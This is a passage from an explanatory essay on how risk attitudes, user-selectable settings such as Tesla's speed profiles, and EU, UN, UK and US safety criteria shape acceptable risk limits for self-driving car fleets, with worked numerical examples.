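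A simple cautious risk function is $r(p) = p^2$. The rescue gamble then scores $0 + 0.5^2 \times 3 = 0.75$, compared with 1 for the certain rescue, so the centre chooses the certain rescue. Under the same function, the car still changes lanes, because changing lanes scores $-2 + 0.999^2 \times 2$, or about −0.0040, and staying scores $-1 + 0.997^2$, or about −0.0060. Squaring roughly doubles the weight of any small chance of harm, so it roughly doubles both of the car's scores and leaves their order unchanged.

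The function gives both of the verdicts that Thoma finds reasonable only if it inflates a 0.1 percent chance by a larger factor than a 0.3 percent chance. The function $r(p) = 1 - \sqrt{1-p}$ does this, because it gives a chance $q$ of the bad outcome a weight of $\sqrt{q}$.

| Option | Risk-neutral | $r(p) = p^2$ | $r(p) = 1 - \sqrt{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% chance of saving three | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
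| Stay in lane | −0.003 | −0.0060 | −0.055 |
| Change lanes | −0.002 | −0.0040 | −0.063 |

With $r(p) = 1 - (1-p)^a$, any positive exponent $a$ below about 0.58 produces both cautious choices, not just the square root.

Such a function has consequences that its supporters might not want. It gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster the weight of one in a thousand. In the cyclist example, the car would follow the cyclist, but it would also rate stopping as no worse than overtaking, although stopping kills twice as many people on average. Someone who would stay in the lane on the dual carriageway may well reject that. Her reason for staying may not be a general attitude to risk. She may object to moving the car into the path of people who were in no danger, rather than to the chance of two deaths at once. Thoma stipulates that everything else is equal, but people may not set such differences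 aside when they judge the case.

The formula also shows that one person can hold both views in Thoma's argument. Applying the square-root function to the total death toll of 100,000 encounters, instead of to each encounter, gives changing lanes a score of about −214 and staying about −312. So a cautious person could keep her own car in its lane and still tell a fleet to change lanes. The economist Paul Samuelson discussed a similar pattern in 1963, and Thoma notes that it is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Nobody in her cases is inconsistent, because one party faces the single choice and another faces the series.

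### When the cars share an error

All these long-run figures assume that the outcomes are independent and the probabilities correct. Outcomes for cars that run the same software are not independent if the cars share a flaw, as the comparison of fleets in the previous section showed. Such a flaw would weaken the main argument for risk neutrality, which is that it is almost certain to do better in the long run.

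Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the software underestimates how fast cars approach from behind, so that the true risk of a fatal crash when changing lanes is 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Changing lanes 100,000 times then kills 200 people on average if the software is sound and 400 if it is flawed. The expected number of deaths is $0.9 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 400 = 220$, still well below the 300 from staying. But the chance that changing lanes turns out worse than staying rises from one in 10,000 to about 10 percent, because if the flaw exists the fleet will almost certainly do worse. Even a million encounters would not reduce that chance, since they would all rely on the same software.

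A risk-neutral regulator would still have the cars change lanes. She would have them stay only if the chance of the flaw were above 50 percent or the flaw were much worse. At a 10 percent chance, the true risk would have to exceed 0.6 percent, six times the estimate. Risk aversion could now affect the choice, but a regulator using the square-root function would also have the cars change lanes, since changing scores about −274 and staying about −312. The two regulators disagree only when the chance of the flaw is between about 25 and 50 percent.

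So the designer's position seems to be "close to risk-neutral". She has no good reason to make each car cautious about independent bad luck, because it averages out, though she may have good reason to worry about a mistake all the cars might share. This caution affects how many cars she releases, how soon, and how much evidence she wants first, but it need not affect how a single car rates a single gap.

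In the example, staying in the lane also relies on the software's estimate of whether the stumbling person will fall. If a flaw doubled both risks, changing lanes would still be the better rule. An operator also wouldn't have to wait for 100,000 encounters to detect a flaw. After 20,000 lane changes, sound software would have caused about 20 fatal crashes and flawed software about 40. An operator who abandoned the rule at 31 or more fatal crashes would catch the flaw about 94 percent of the time and give up a sound rule only about 1 percent of the time. If the flaw were caught then, about 20 more people would have died than if the cars had stayed in lane, instead of 100 more. This works only if the operator counts such crashes reliably and is willing to act on them.

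### Choosing for someone else

A designer who takes the user's side still has to choose on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk differ and are mostly unknown to her. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* discusses this problem with a medical example. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10 percent chance of shortening it by eighteen years, an average loss of 1.8 years. A patient may reasonably choose either. Thoma distinguishes three views on how someone else may choose for the patient: the chooser may follow any reasonable attitude to risk, must follow one particular attitude that morality requires, or must defer to the patient's own.

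Buchak combines the last two. Her rule is to follow the other person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise to apply the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. She argues that, within those bounds, a reasonable person could complain if someone took too much risk on her behalf, but not if they were too cautious. Thoma points out that Buchak's 2017 paper does not explain this asymmetry. It isn't obvious, since a patient who misses a good chance of a cure because someone else was cautious also has a complaint. Thoma cites Hecht, who argues that a chooser may gamble on behalf of someone badly off if the gamble could give her a minimally decent life.

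The case for deferring to a person's attitude to risk depends on what kind of attitude it is. If a cautious person values safety itself, someone who gambles for her takes away something she cares about even when the gamble succeeds. If caution is only her way of pursuing other ends, someone who pursues those ends more boldly has arguably served her just as well. Thoma thinks the usual arguments for deference extend to the first kind of attitude but doubts that they extend to the second. She suggests that a cautious person might even like having someone more daring act for her.

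Both halves of Buchak's rule work better for a single patient than for several people on a road. In the lane-change case, the person at the roadside faces a 0.3 percent chance of death if the car stays in its lane and none if it moves. Whatever their attitudes to risk, he is better off if the car changes lanes, and the two people in the other car are better off if it stays. The car therefore cannot defer to everyone, and following "the most cautious reasonable attitude" means staying, which protects the two but leaves him in danger. Their disagreement is about who bears the danger, and no attitude to risk can settle it. The passenger, whose attitude the car would follow on the low-level view, is in no danger.

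Designers might hope to copy what people do when they choose for others, but the evidence gives them little to copy. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They measured the difference between choices for oneself and for someone else in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more risk for the other person. Overall it was 0.009, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.092 to 0.109, so practically nothing. The type of decision mattered more:

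- In medical decisions people took less risk for others (−0.297).
- In decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask someone out, they took more (0.571). All of those studies used or adapted one set of scenarios, though.
- In financial decisions there was no overall difference (0.036), but people took less risk for others when the choice was about losses (−0.264).

None of these is driving, which resembles the medical cases in that people can die. That would suggest more caution on others' behalf, but the medical choices were hypothetical, and only five of the 78 effects in the analysis concerned choices for a group. An average near zero can also hide opposite shifts. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports an experiment in which risk-averse people took more risk for a stranger than for themselves and risk-seeking people took less, but these shifts did not appear when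 people chose for a friend. People may also not be trying to defer to the other person's preferences at all. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which Polman and Wu found little relation between what people predict others would choose and what they choose for them.

### Settings chosen by the user

A designer who doesn't know her users' attitudes could let them choose. Some writers on driverless cars have proposed ethics settings that each owner adjusts, and Thoma observes that if reasonable people disagree about risk as well as values, the same reasoning supports risk settings. (Getting an AI agent to understand a user's preferences is a harder problem, which "Delegating risky choices to software agents" takes up.)

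The main argument for such settings is that imposing a single setting on everyone would be paternalistic. A related argument appeals to liberal neutrality, the idea that a state or a powerful company should not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. Thoma adds that owners often feel responsible for what their cars do, and may witness the crash and have to live with the memory. Feeling responsible for a choice they didn't make, and wouldn't have made, is a burden.

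Thoma identifies a gap in the charge of paternalism, since overriding someone's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was hers to make. A passenger has a good claim to decide whether to accept a rougher ride or a greater chance of injury to herself for the sake of arriving sooner. She has a much weaker claim to decide how much danger the cyclist should face, so denying her that choice is no more paternalistic than imposing a speed limit.

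According to Thoma, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object on different grounds, arguing that letting people choose their own settings could leave everyone worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selfish setting lowers a passenger's yearly chance of death by one in a million, but that every million cars using it cause three more expected deaths a year among other road users. Each owner is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the others choose. But if all of them choose it, each owner's chance of death falls by one in a million because of her own car and rises by about three in a million because of everyone else's. They would all be safer if a considerate setting were compulsory, and they could agree to that without anyone overriding their interests.

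This reply is strong where one person's setting affects another's safety, as it usually does in traffic. It doesn't cover Thoma's own cases, where the encounters are independent. In those cases, a compulsory risk-neutral rule would affect a risk-averse owner only by making her car take a gamble she would have refused. She has no selfish temptation to overcome, so she gains nothing from an agreement, and a regulator would have to justify the rule by the lives it saves overall. The reply also leaves out people who don't own cars with settings. A cyclist without a car bears the extra danger from selfish settings and gets none of the benefit, so the case for a compulsory setting is even stronger for her.

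Tesla already sells a limited version of such a choice. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. As of July 2026 the Model Y manual, in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, offered five speed profiles:

- Sloth, the default, drives at or below the speed limit.
- Chill uses slower lanes and rarely changes lane.
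- Standard drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic.
- Hurry is faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max is faster again, with frequent lane changes.

The driver can switch profiles by rolling a button on the steering wheel, and the car keeps the chosen one for the next trip. The available profiles vary by country. When version 14 of the software reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven found four profiles, and Mad Max was not among them.

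These profiles are not quite attitudes to risk in Thoma's sense. A driver who picks Hurry is mostly saying that she values her time more, which a risk-neutral person could say too. Her choice changes how the car trades speed against danger, and some of that danger falls on other people. The profiles also give her less precise control. According to the release notes reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* (2025), drivers previously used the same button to set exactly how far above or below the limit the car could go. Now they choose a profile, which Tesla defines, and the software works out a speed from it, the limit and the surrounding traffic.

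The release notes for the version that introduced Mad Max, copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, warn that the system's speed may differ from the speed limit and that the driver is always responsible for the speed. Some drivers then reported on social media that cars using the profile could exceed posted limits. On 24 October 2025 NHTSA said it was seeking information from Tesla, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). It added that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic law.

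That was a question to the company, not a finding against the profile. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation earlier the same month, covering 2.9 million Teslas and 58 reports of traffic violations with the system on, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the count was 62 by December and that the agency gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer. The alleged violations include running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. These reports don't show whether drivers who choose faster profiles crash more often.

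NHTSA's statement makes the low-level agent, here the driver, responsible for the choice of speed. This is defensible while the driver sits at the controls, picks the profile and can brake at any moment. But Thoma's point about fairness applies to what the driver doesn't control. If a profile makes the car exceed the speed limit, the car is following a rule that Tesla wrote for everyone who selects that profile. A robotaxi passenger isn't driving, so responsibility can't be divided this way. In October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. The agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

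Even with a driver present, a regulator has to assess the settings together. Suppose the fastest profile causes twice as much expected harm per kilometre as the default, and drivers use it for a fifth of all kilometres and the default for the rest. The fleet then causes 20 percent more expected harm than a regulator would predict from tests of the default alone. The regulator could allow the choice and still control the total by judging the fleet on the profiles people actually use and ruling out any profile that puts too much risk on bystanders. Owners would then be free to choose a slower or gentler ride, but they could choose a faster one only if the regulator had already counted the added risk.

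## Setting the overall limit on risk

A regulator who has worked out how much harm a fleet causes, with all its settings counted, still needs a limit to compare it with. There are six main ways of fixing one:

- a fixed rate, such as a set number of deaths per hour of driving
- no more risk than the transport that the machine replaces
- less risk than human drivers cause on average
- no more risk than a careful and competent driver causes
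- risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which obliges developers to keep adding safety measures until the next one costs far too much for what it achieves
- no "unreasonable" risk, which leaves somebody to define "unreasonable"

The same car can pass one of these tests and fail another, and laws often combine several of them.

### Deaths per mile and deaths per hour

Road statistics usually give deaths per mile, while the one figure in European law is per hour of operation. Comparing the two requires an average speed. Take one death per 100 million miles, a round number close to the recent American rate, and an average of 30 mph:

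$$\frac{1\ \text{death}}{100{,}000{,}000\ \text{miles}} \times 30\ \frac{\text{miles}}{\text{hour}} = 3 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{deaths per hour}$$

That is 3 deaths in 10 million hours. Suppose the regulator who licenses the car behind the cyclist sets a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour, which is three times as strict. At 30 mph a car covers 300 million miles in 10 million hours, so the limit allows one death per 300 million miles, or about two per billion kilometres. The parity argument earlier used invented figures of six per billion kilometres for all drivers and four for careful ones.

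A rate does not cap the number of deaths. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would reach the limit with about one death every 2.7 years. A hundred thousand such cars could cause 36 or 37 deaths a year and still comply.

The choice of unit also matters. At 60 mph the same hourly limit allows one death per 600 million miles, and at 15 mph one per 150 million. A car that takes forty minutes over a ten-mile trip is therefore allowed twice the risk of a car that takes twenty. Slower crashes kill fewer people, so the slow car may not need the extra allowance, and a regulator can remove it by setting the limit per mile or per trip.

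She also has to say which deaths count. National statistics count each death once, even if two cars were in the crash. Suppose there are 100 deaths, 40 of them in two-car crashes. If each car's record includes every death in any crash it was involved in, those 40 appear twice and the records add up to 140. A fleet that drives exactly like everyone else would then look 40 percent worse than the national rate. Counting only the deaths the fleet causes avoids this, but then someone has to rule on the cause of each crash.

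### Fixed rates and human benchmarks

A fixed rate has the advantage that everyone knows it in advance and engineers can divide it into risk budgets for trips and manoeuvres (see "Turning the limit into a rule for single decisions"). But someone has to justify the number, usually by comparing it with existing transport anyway. The number also doesn't fall as roads get safer. According to the UK Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65 percent by 2035, compared with 2022–2024. If it succeeds and traffic doesn't grow, a fleet held to today's rate would be nearly three times as dangerous as the traffic around it by 2035.

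A limit set by comparison with human drivers changes as their safety record does, but the regulator has to choose what to compare the machine with. "Existing transport" suggests the same service on the same roads, so a driverless bus would have to be as safe as a bus with a driver. "The average human driver" includes people driving at night, in snow and on unlit country roads. Suppose human drivers cause 3 deaths per 10 million hours nationwide, but only 2 on the streets and in the weather where a robotaxi company operates. A robotaxi that causes 2.5 is safer than the average driver but still makes those streets more dangerous.

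The average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is the main reason to prefer a careful and competent driver as the benchmark. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, consulted on three possible standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a "fault accident", or safer overall than the average driver. All the respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about everything beyond that.

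The second option, causing no at-fault crashes, still allows some avoidable ones, although it sounds the strictest because the only crashes left are those that other people cause. Fault is a legal judgement on one crash at a time, so a car can be blameless in a crash that it could easily have avoided by allowing for someone else's mistake.

Nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a separate group, so regulators tend to describe how such a driver behaves. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to turn the examiners' assessment framework into a list of competencies for machines.

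A driving test works for people because someone who can handle the tested situations can usually handle similar ones, but this may not be true of a machine. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a published roundtable, the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes testing a commonly used computer vision system. With a little random noise in the video, the system failed over long sequences to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests, who were so obvious to a human viewer that no driving examiner would think to check whether a learner could see them.

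### What it costs to be safer

None of the human benchmarks requires a developer who has met them to reduce risk further, even at little cost. The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) does require further reductions when they are reasonably practicable. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describe ALARP as a UK legal requirement for a system's overall risk.

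To decide what is reasonable, analysts compare the cost of a safety measure with the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of a million people would pay £2 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life in this group, not the price of any particular person. Richer people can pay more for safety, so governments normally use one average figure for everybody. Otherwise, a developer could justify weaker protection in poor districts, much as the software Goodall imagined passed closer to pedestrians there.

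Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars drives 3,000 hours per car each year for five years, or 150 million hours in total. At the limit of 1 death per 10 million hours, the fleet would cause 15 expected deaths. Adding an extra £500 sensor to every car would cost £5 million. If the sensor prevented three of the deaths, that would be about £1.7 million per death prevented, less than the £2 million that people would pay, so the developer should fit it. If a second sensor cost £5,000 per car and prevented one more death, it would cost £50 million, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

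British law requires safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. A developer would therefore probably have to fit a sensor that cost £3 million for each death prevented, even if it failed an ordinary cost-benefit test.

ALARP sets no maximum level of risk. A very dangerous machine that nobody could improve at a bearable cost would satisfy it, which is why regulators usually combine it with a maximum. It also leaves open who bears the remaining risk. Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can meet ALARP but balance the individual risks differently. For example, more sensitive detection makes a car less likely to miss a pedestrian but more likely to brake for something that isn't there, which endangers the people behind it.

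Suppose that careful drivers cause 1.5 deaths per 10 million hours on the robotaxi company's streets. The six criteria then allow quite different amounts of risk:

| Criterion | Deaths allowed per 10 million hours |
|---|---|
| Fixed rate chosen by the regulator | 1 |
| No worse than existing transport on the same streets | 2 |
| Better than the average driver nationwide | just under 3 |
| As good as a careful and competent driver on the same streets | 1.5 |
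| As low as reasonably practicable, after fitting the first sensor | 0.8 |
| No unreasonable risk, as EU law defines it | 2 |

The ALARP figure would fall if sensors became cheaper. The EU figure equals the one for existing transport because of how the European Commission defines "unreasonable".

### The law in late 2026

#### European Union

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. In practice, this is the "no worse than existing transport" test.

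The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria for its own vehicle, and must take into account any existing accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. A footnote gives the only number for overall risk, an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation (1 in 10 million) that "could be considered" for bringing such systems to market. This figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and is the same as the limit in the example. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

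In March 2026 the European Commission amended the regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which changes several definitions and adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It leaves the definition of unreasonable risk and the footnote unchanged. During valet parking, which has a top speed of 30 km/h, the car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. For car parks, this comes close to the flat rule against hitting anyone that would be unworkable on an open road.

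For other uses, a separate rule caps the total risk indirectly by allowing manufacturers to register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year in the EU. If each ran for 3,000 hours a year at the indicative rate, the expected number of deaths from the vehicles registered in one year would be about 0.45 annually.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the approach while the regulation was in draft. It wanted manufacturers to use recent accident data for the particular service and area, and it warned that old national totals could make valet parking less safe. The arithmetic supports this warning, because a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour allows one death per 50 million miles at 5 mph. That is six times as many deaths per mile as at 30 mph, in a place where cars already move slowly. ETSC also wanted the criteria to be stricter than current safety levels, arguing that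 automated vehicles should help meet the EU's targets for reducing road deaths.

#### United Nations

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules, known as WP.29, adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. No. 185 cannot take effect before 2027, because the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July and countries then had six months to object, as the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) shows. UN News (2026) had expected both regulations to enter into force in about a month. Countries may also have to write the rules into their own law, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes for Canada.

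The UN standard combines two of the six criteria. A driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and, "as a general concept", at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to argue this in a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. According to Bennett Jones, the system also may not rely on learning that modifies it in real time, which could soon make the car on the road differ from the one in the safety case.

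The competent and careful driver remains a loose benchmark. Under the wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it. They could use different methods, and none would count as better than the others. One company could use crash rates and another a computer model of an attentive driver's reactions, and their cars might not be equally safe.

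#### United Kingdom

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them. Vehicles that meet the first aim could still fail to improve road safety if cheap rides added enough traffic.

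Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the act until the statement takes effect, which requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The official legislation website still lists the section as not in force. The consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

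The act would allow a standard above careful and competent driving, but the draft principles do not set one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adding to the international rules would delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them. The draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules.

The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. Both inferences can fail. Cars that share a flaw can behave well in every test and still kill more people than careful drivers would, and any extra traffic the cars create could offset the gain in safety. The act also requires the transport secretary to assess the whole fleet's performance each year, which gives the department a chance to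 catch such failures.

#### United States

The United States does not yet have a federal limit on the risk from automated vehicles. In July 2026 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, announced that it was speeding up work on the first performance standards for these vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for the standards, but it gives no maximum rate of deaths or injuries.

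Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the government's regulatory agenda, published on 7 July, includes an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on assessing automated driving, planned for October 2026. An agency uses such a notice to ask for comments before it proposes any rule. NHTSA expects to identify the competencies that a driving system needs and to test them objectively and repeatably. It also plans to choose measures for predicting and tracking safety on the road.

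American law requires objective tests for vehicle standards, which affects the choice of criterion. An engineer can test whether a car stops for a school bus, but it is harder to design a test of "careful and competent" driving that gives the same result every time. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* links NHTSA's rulemaking to incidents with robotaxis in construction zones, near school buses and around emergency crews.

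Companies don't have to wait for the standards. In the same announcement, NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under special oversight. A month earlier it had withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports a 23 October proposal on lamps for automated vehicles.

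### How safe the public wants the cars to be

When an earlier UK government proposed the competent and careful safety standard, 56 percent of consultation respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Several critics wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. The percentages do not measure public opinion, because people choose whether to answer a government consultation and many who do have a stake in the outcome.

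DG Cities, a research consultancy, surveyed people about accepting automated vehicles. Safety was not a priority for many respondents, but the consultancy concluded that making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support.

The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops in three places, where members of the public discussed the "careful and competent" standard. It published the results as *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Participants often found the phrase ambiguous. They gave the standard moderate support, and more once they understood that it meant better than average. They described good driving by what a driver does, such as anticipating hazards, and rarely by crash numbers. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark.

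These findings suggest that many people want more than average safety, but they don't establish how much more. Six workshops can show how people reason, but not what share of the country would accept a car that is twice as safe as a human driver and reject one that is only 10 percent safer. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask a representative sample about specific levels of safety.

When the industry began to attract serious money, Koopman's expert judgement was that self-driving cars would need to be 10 to 100 times as safe as human drivers. He gave two reasons. After a fatal crash, the public and the courts will see the one victim and not the people whom the technology has statistically saved. And nobody will know how safe the cars are when they first arrive, so they need a margin in case the road turns out harder than the tests. With a human baseline of one death per 100 million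 miles, a tenfold improvement means one death per billion miles. At 30 mph that is 0.3 deaths per 10 million hours, less than a third of what the example limit allows.

The first reason is about keeping public trust, so it wouldn't persuade someone who cares only about the number of deaths, but the second should.

### What an average can hide

A fleet can meet a limit on total deaths and still put one group in more danger, as in the earlier example of the cyclists. Suppose human drivers would kill 300 people over 30 billion miles, 3 of them wheelchair users. A fleet that killed 100 people over the same distance, 9 of them wheelchair users, would exactly meet the limit of one death per 300 million miles but would triple the danger to wheelchair users.

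Koopman explains why a system that learns from examples may be worse at recognising wheelchair users. It judges whether an object resembles the people it has seen before, and wheelchair users appear rarely in randomly collected data. So few of them die that the total number of deaths would hardly reveal the problem. A regulator could detect it by applying the European expert group's rule that no category of road user may be worse off, but only if the regulator makes wheelchair users a category and can collect enough data about them.

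A low average death rate can also hide driving that would be plainly negligent in a person. A fleet might kill a third as many people as human drivers do and still pass stopped school buses in a way that no careful driver would. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus and hits a child can't defend herself by citing twenty years of good driving, because a court judges how she drove on that occasion.

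Someone who cares only about totals can answer that the average already includes any child the fleet hits, and that banning the fleet would kill more people than it saved. That is a good argument against a ban but a poor one for leaving the fault in place, since the developer could correct it and keep the gains. The fault may have killed nobody so far only because few cars have met a school bus. A November 2026 opinion piece in Streetsblog adds that crash statistics leave out problems such as blocked bike lanes and obstructed ambulances. It proposes that the new American standards also test how a vehicle behaves in situations that ordinary rules don't cover.

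A regulator can combine a limit on total risk with minimum requirements that a good overall record cannot offset. The EU regulation does this to some extent. For instance, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace.

### The cost of waiting

Tightening the limit may keep a useful car off the road for longer. The best-known estimate of the harm from such delay comes from a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Menon and Alexander summarise this line of work as finding that releasing automated cars as soon as they are slightly safer than conventional ones could save 500,000 lives over fifty years, compared with a more cautious policy. The estimate is a projection of the deaths delay could cause, not a count of deaths it has caused, and it rests on assumptions made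 almost a decade ago about how fast the cars would spread and improve.

A smaller invented case shows how the argument works. Human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on trips that automated cars could make. The cars available now would replace human drivers on half of those trips and cause 10 percent fewer deaths on them. A version that is 75 percent safer is ten years away. Releasing the first version now instead of waiting would save 50 people a year, or 500 by the time the better one arrives.

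As with the parity argument, doubt about the estimate can reverse the result. If there is a 10 percent chance that the cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers and would cause 500 extra deaths a year, the expected effect of releasing them is $0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 500 = -5$, or five more deaths a year. Cars believed to be 75 percent safer, with the same chance of being twice as dangerous, would still save about 288 lives a year on average. The case for an early release therefore gets stronger as the estimated margin grows, which supports Koopman's demand for a margin even if the only aim is to save lives. A regulator can reduce the possible loss by releasing a few cars first and withdrawing them if they do badly, provided that a few cars can produce enough evidence.

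Some developers might even want to release cars that are worse than human drivers, expecting them to improve with experience. William Widen, a law professor who took part in the same roundtable, calls this a "losses now, gains later" justification and compares it to using people on the roads as guinea pigs. He objected that a 2021 stock market filing by Aurora, a self-driving technology company, did not make clear which standard the company would apply before removing its safety drivers. The people who die in the early period of such a policy are not the ones who benefit later, and they have not agreed to the exchange. Menon and Alexander see the time engineers have to think as a further reason to expect more of self-driving cars than parity with human drivers.

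The argument from delay also tends to assume that the only choices are to release the cars or to wait. Koopman argued in 2021 that driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking would probably save more lives in the short term, because manufacturers could put it in every new vehicle at once. Driver assistance also makes human drivers safer, so an automated car has to be safer still to be an improvement. Suppose emergency braking cut human-caused deaths in the invented case from 1,000 to 850. On the automated car's half of the trips, human drivers would then cause 425 deaths a year, while the first version of the automated car would cause 450 unless its developer had improved it in the meantime.

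## Limiting the mission and the road conditions in advance

An operator can bring a fleet under the limit by keeping it off the roads where it drives badly, even if its driving doesn't improve. Before any trip begins, the operational design domain restricts the conditions the cars may drive in, and the mission scope restricts what people may use them for.

### Writing the operational design domain

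A written domain is mostly a list of road types, speeds, weather, light and places, sometimes with traffic as well. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) contains a very broad one, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) last approved in November 2025. It includes:

- every kind of road that a taxi or delivery car can reach, from freeways to driveways
- every speed limit
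- every hour of the day and night
- all rain and fog, but no driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road
- the area on an attached map

It has no entry for traffic. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, oversees Waymo's passenger service. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger area.

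A narrower domain for the car behind the cyclist might include only city roads with limits up to 40 mph, in daylight or under street lights, with less than 10 millimetres of rain an hour, no standing water and no roadworks. It might also limit the traffic the car meets by keeping it away from a stadium for an hour after a match. Each condition needs a threshold and a way to measure it. A weather service can report rainfall in millimetres per hour, but deciding whether snow or ice is "widespread" takes judgement, and two people could judge the same street differently.

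Waymo also keeps tighter limits of its own inside the approved domain. It can restrict some or all of its cars at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather, and it can shrink the area where they drive. The approved domain excludes snow and ice but doesn't mention floodwater, so keeping the cars off flooded streets depends on Waymo's own restrictions and on the cars themselves.

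The narrower domain removes some choices before the car sets out. Because it excludes heavy rain, the car should never have to decide whether to overtake the cyclist in a downpour. In light rain, the car still has to choose a gap, a speed and a following distance, and the cyclist can fall even on a dry road. A broad domain leaves more decisions to the software. Waymo says its system tends to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. Its engineers therefore had to decide how the car behaves in weather that would keep a more restricted car at the depot.

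### The arithmetic of leaving conditions out

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's cars would spend 90 percent of their hours on dry roads, 9 percent in heavy rain and 1 percent on flooded roads. On flooded roads, they would cause one death per 100,000 hours.

| Condition | Share of hours | Deaths per 10 million hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads | 90% | 0.8 | 0.72 |
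| Heavy rain | 9% | 3 | 0.27 |
| Flooded roads | 1% | 100 | 1.00 |
| All conditions | 100% | | 1.99 |

The total is about 2 deaths per 10 million hours, twice the limit in the earlier example. Half of the deaths happen in the one hour in a hundred that the cars spend in floods. If the company excludes floods and the cars never miss one, the rate falls to the limit:

$$\frac{0.72 + 0.27}{0.99} = 1.0$$

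Now suppose the cars miss a tenth of the floods. They then spend 0.1 percent of the original hours on flooded roads, which adds 0.1 to the numerator:

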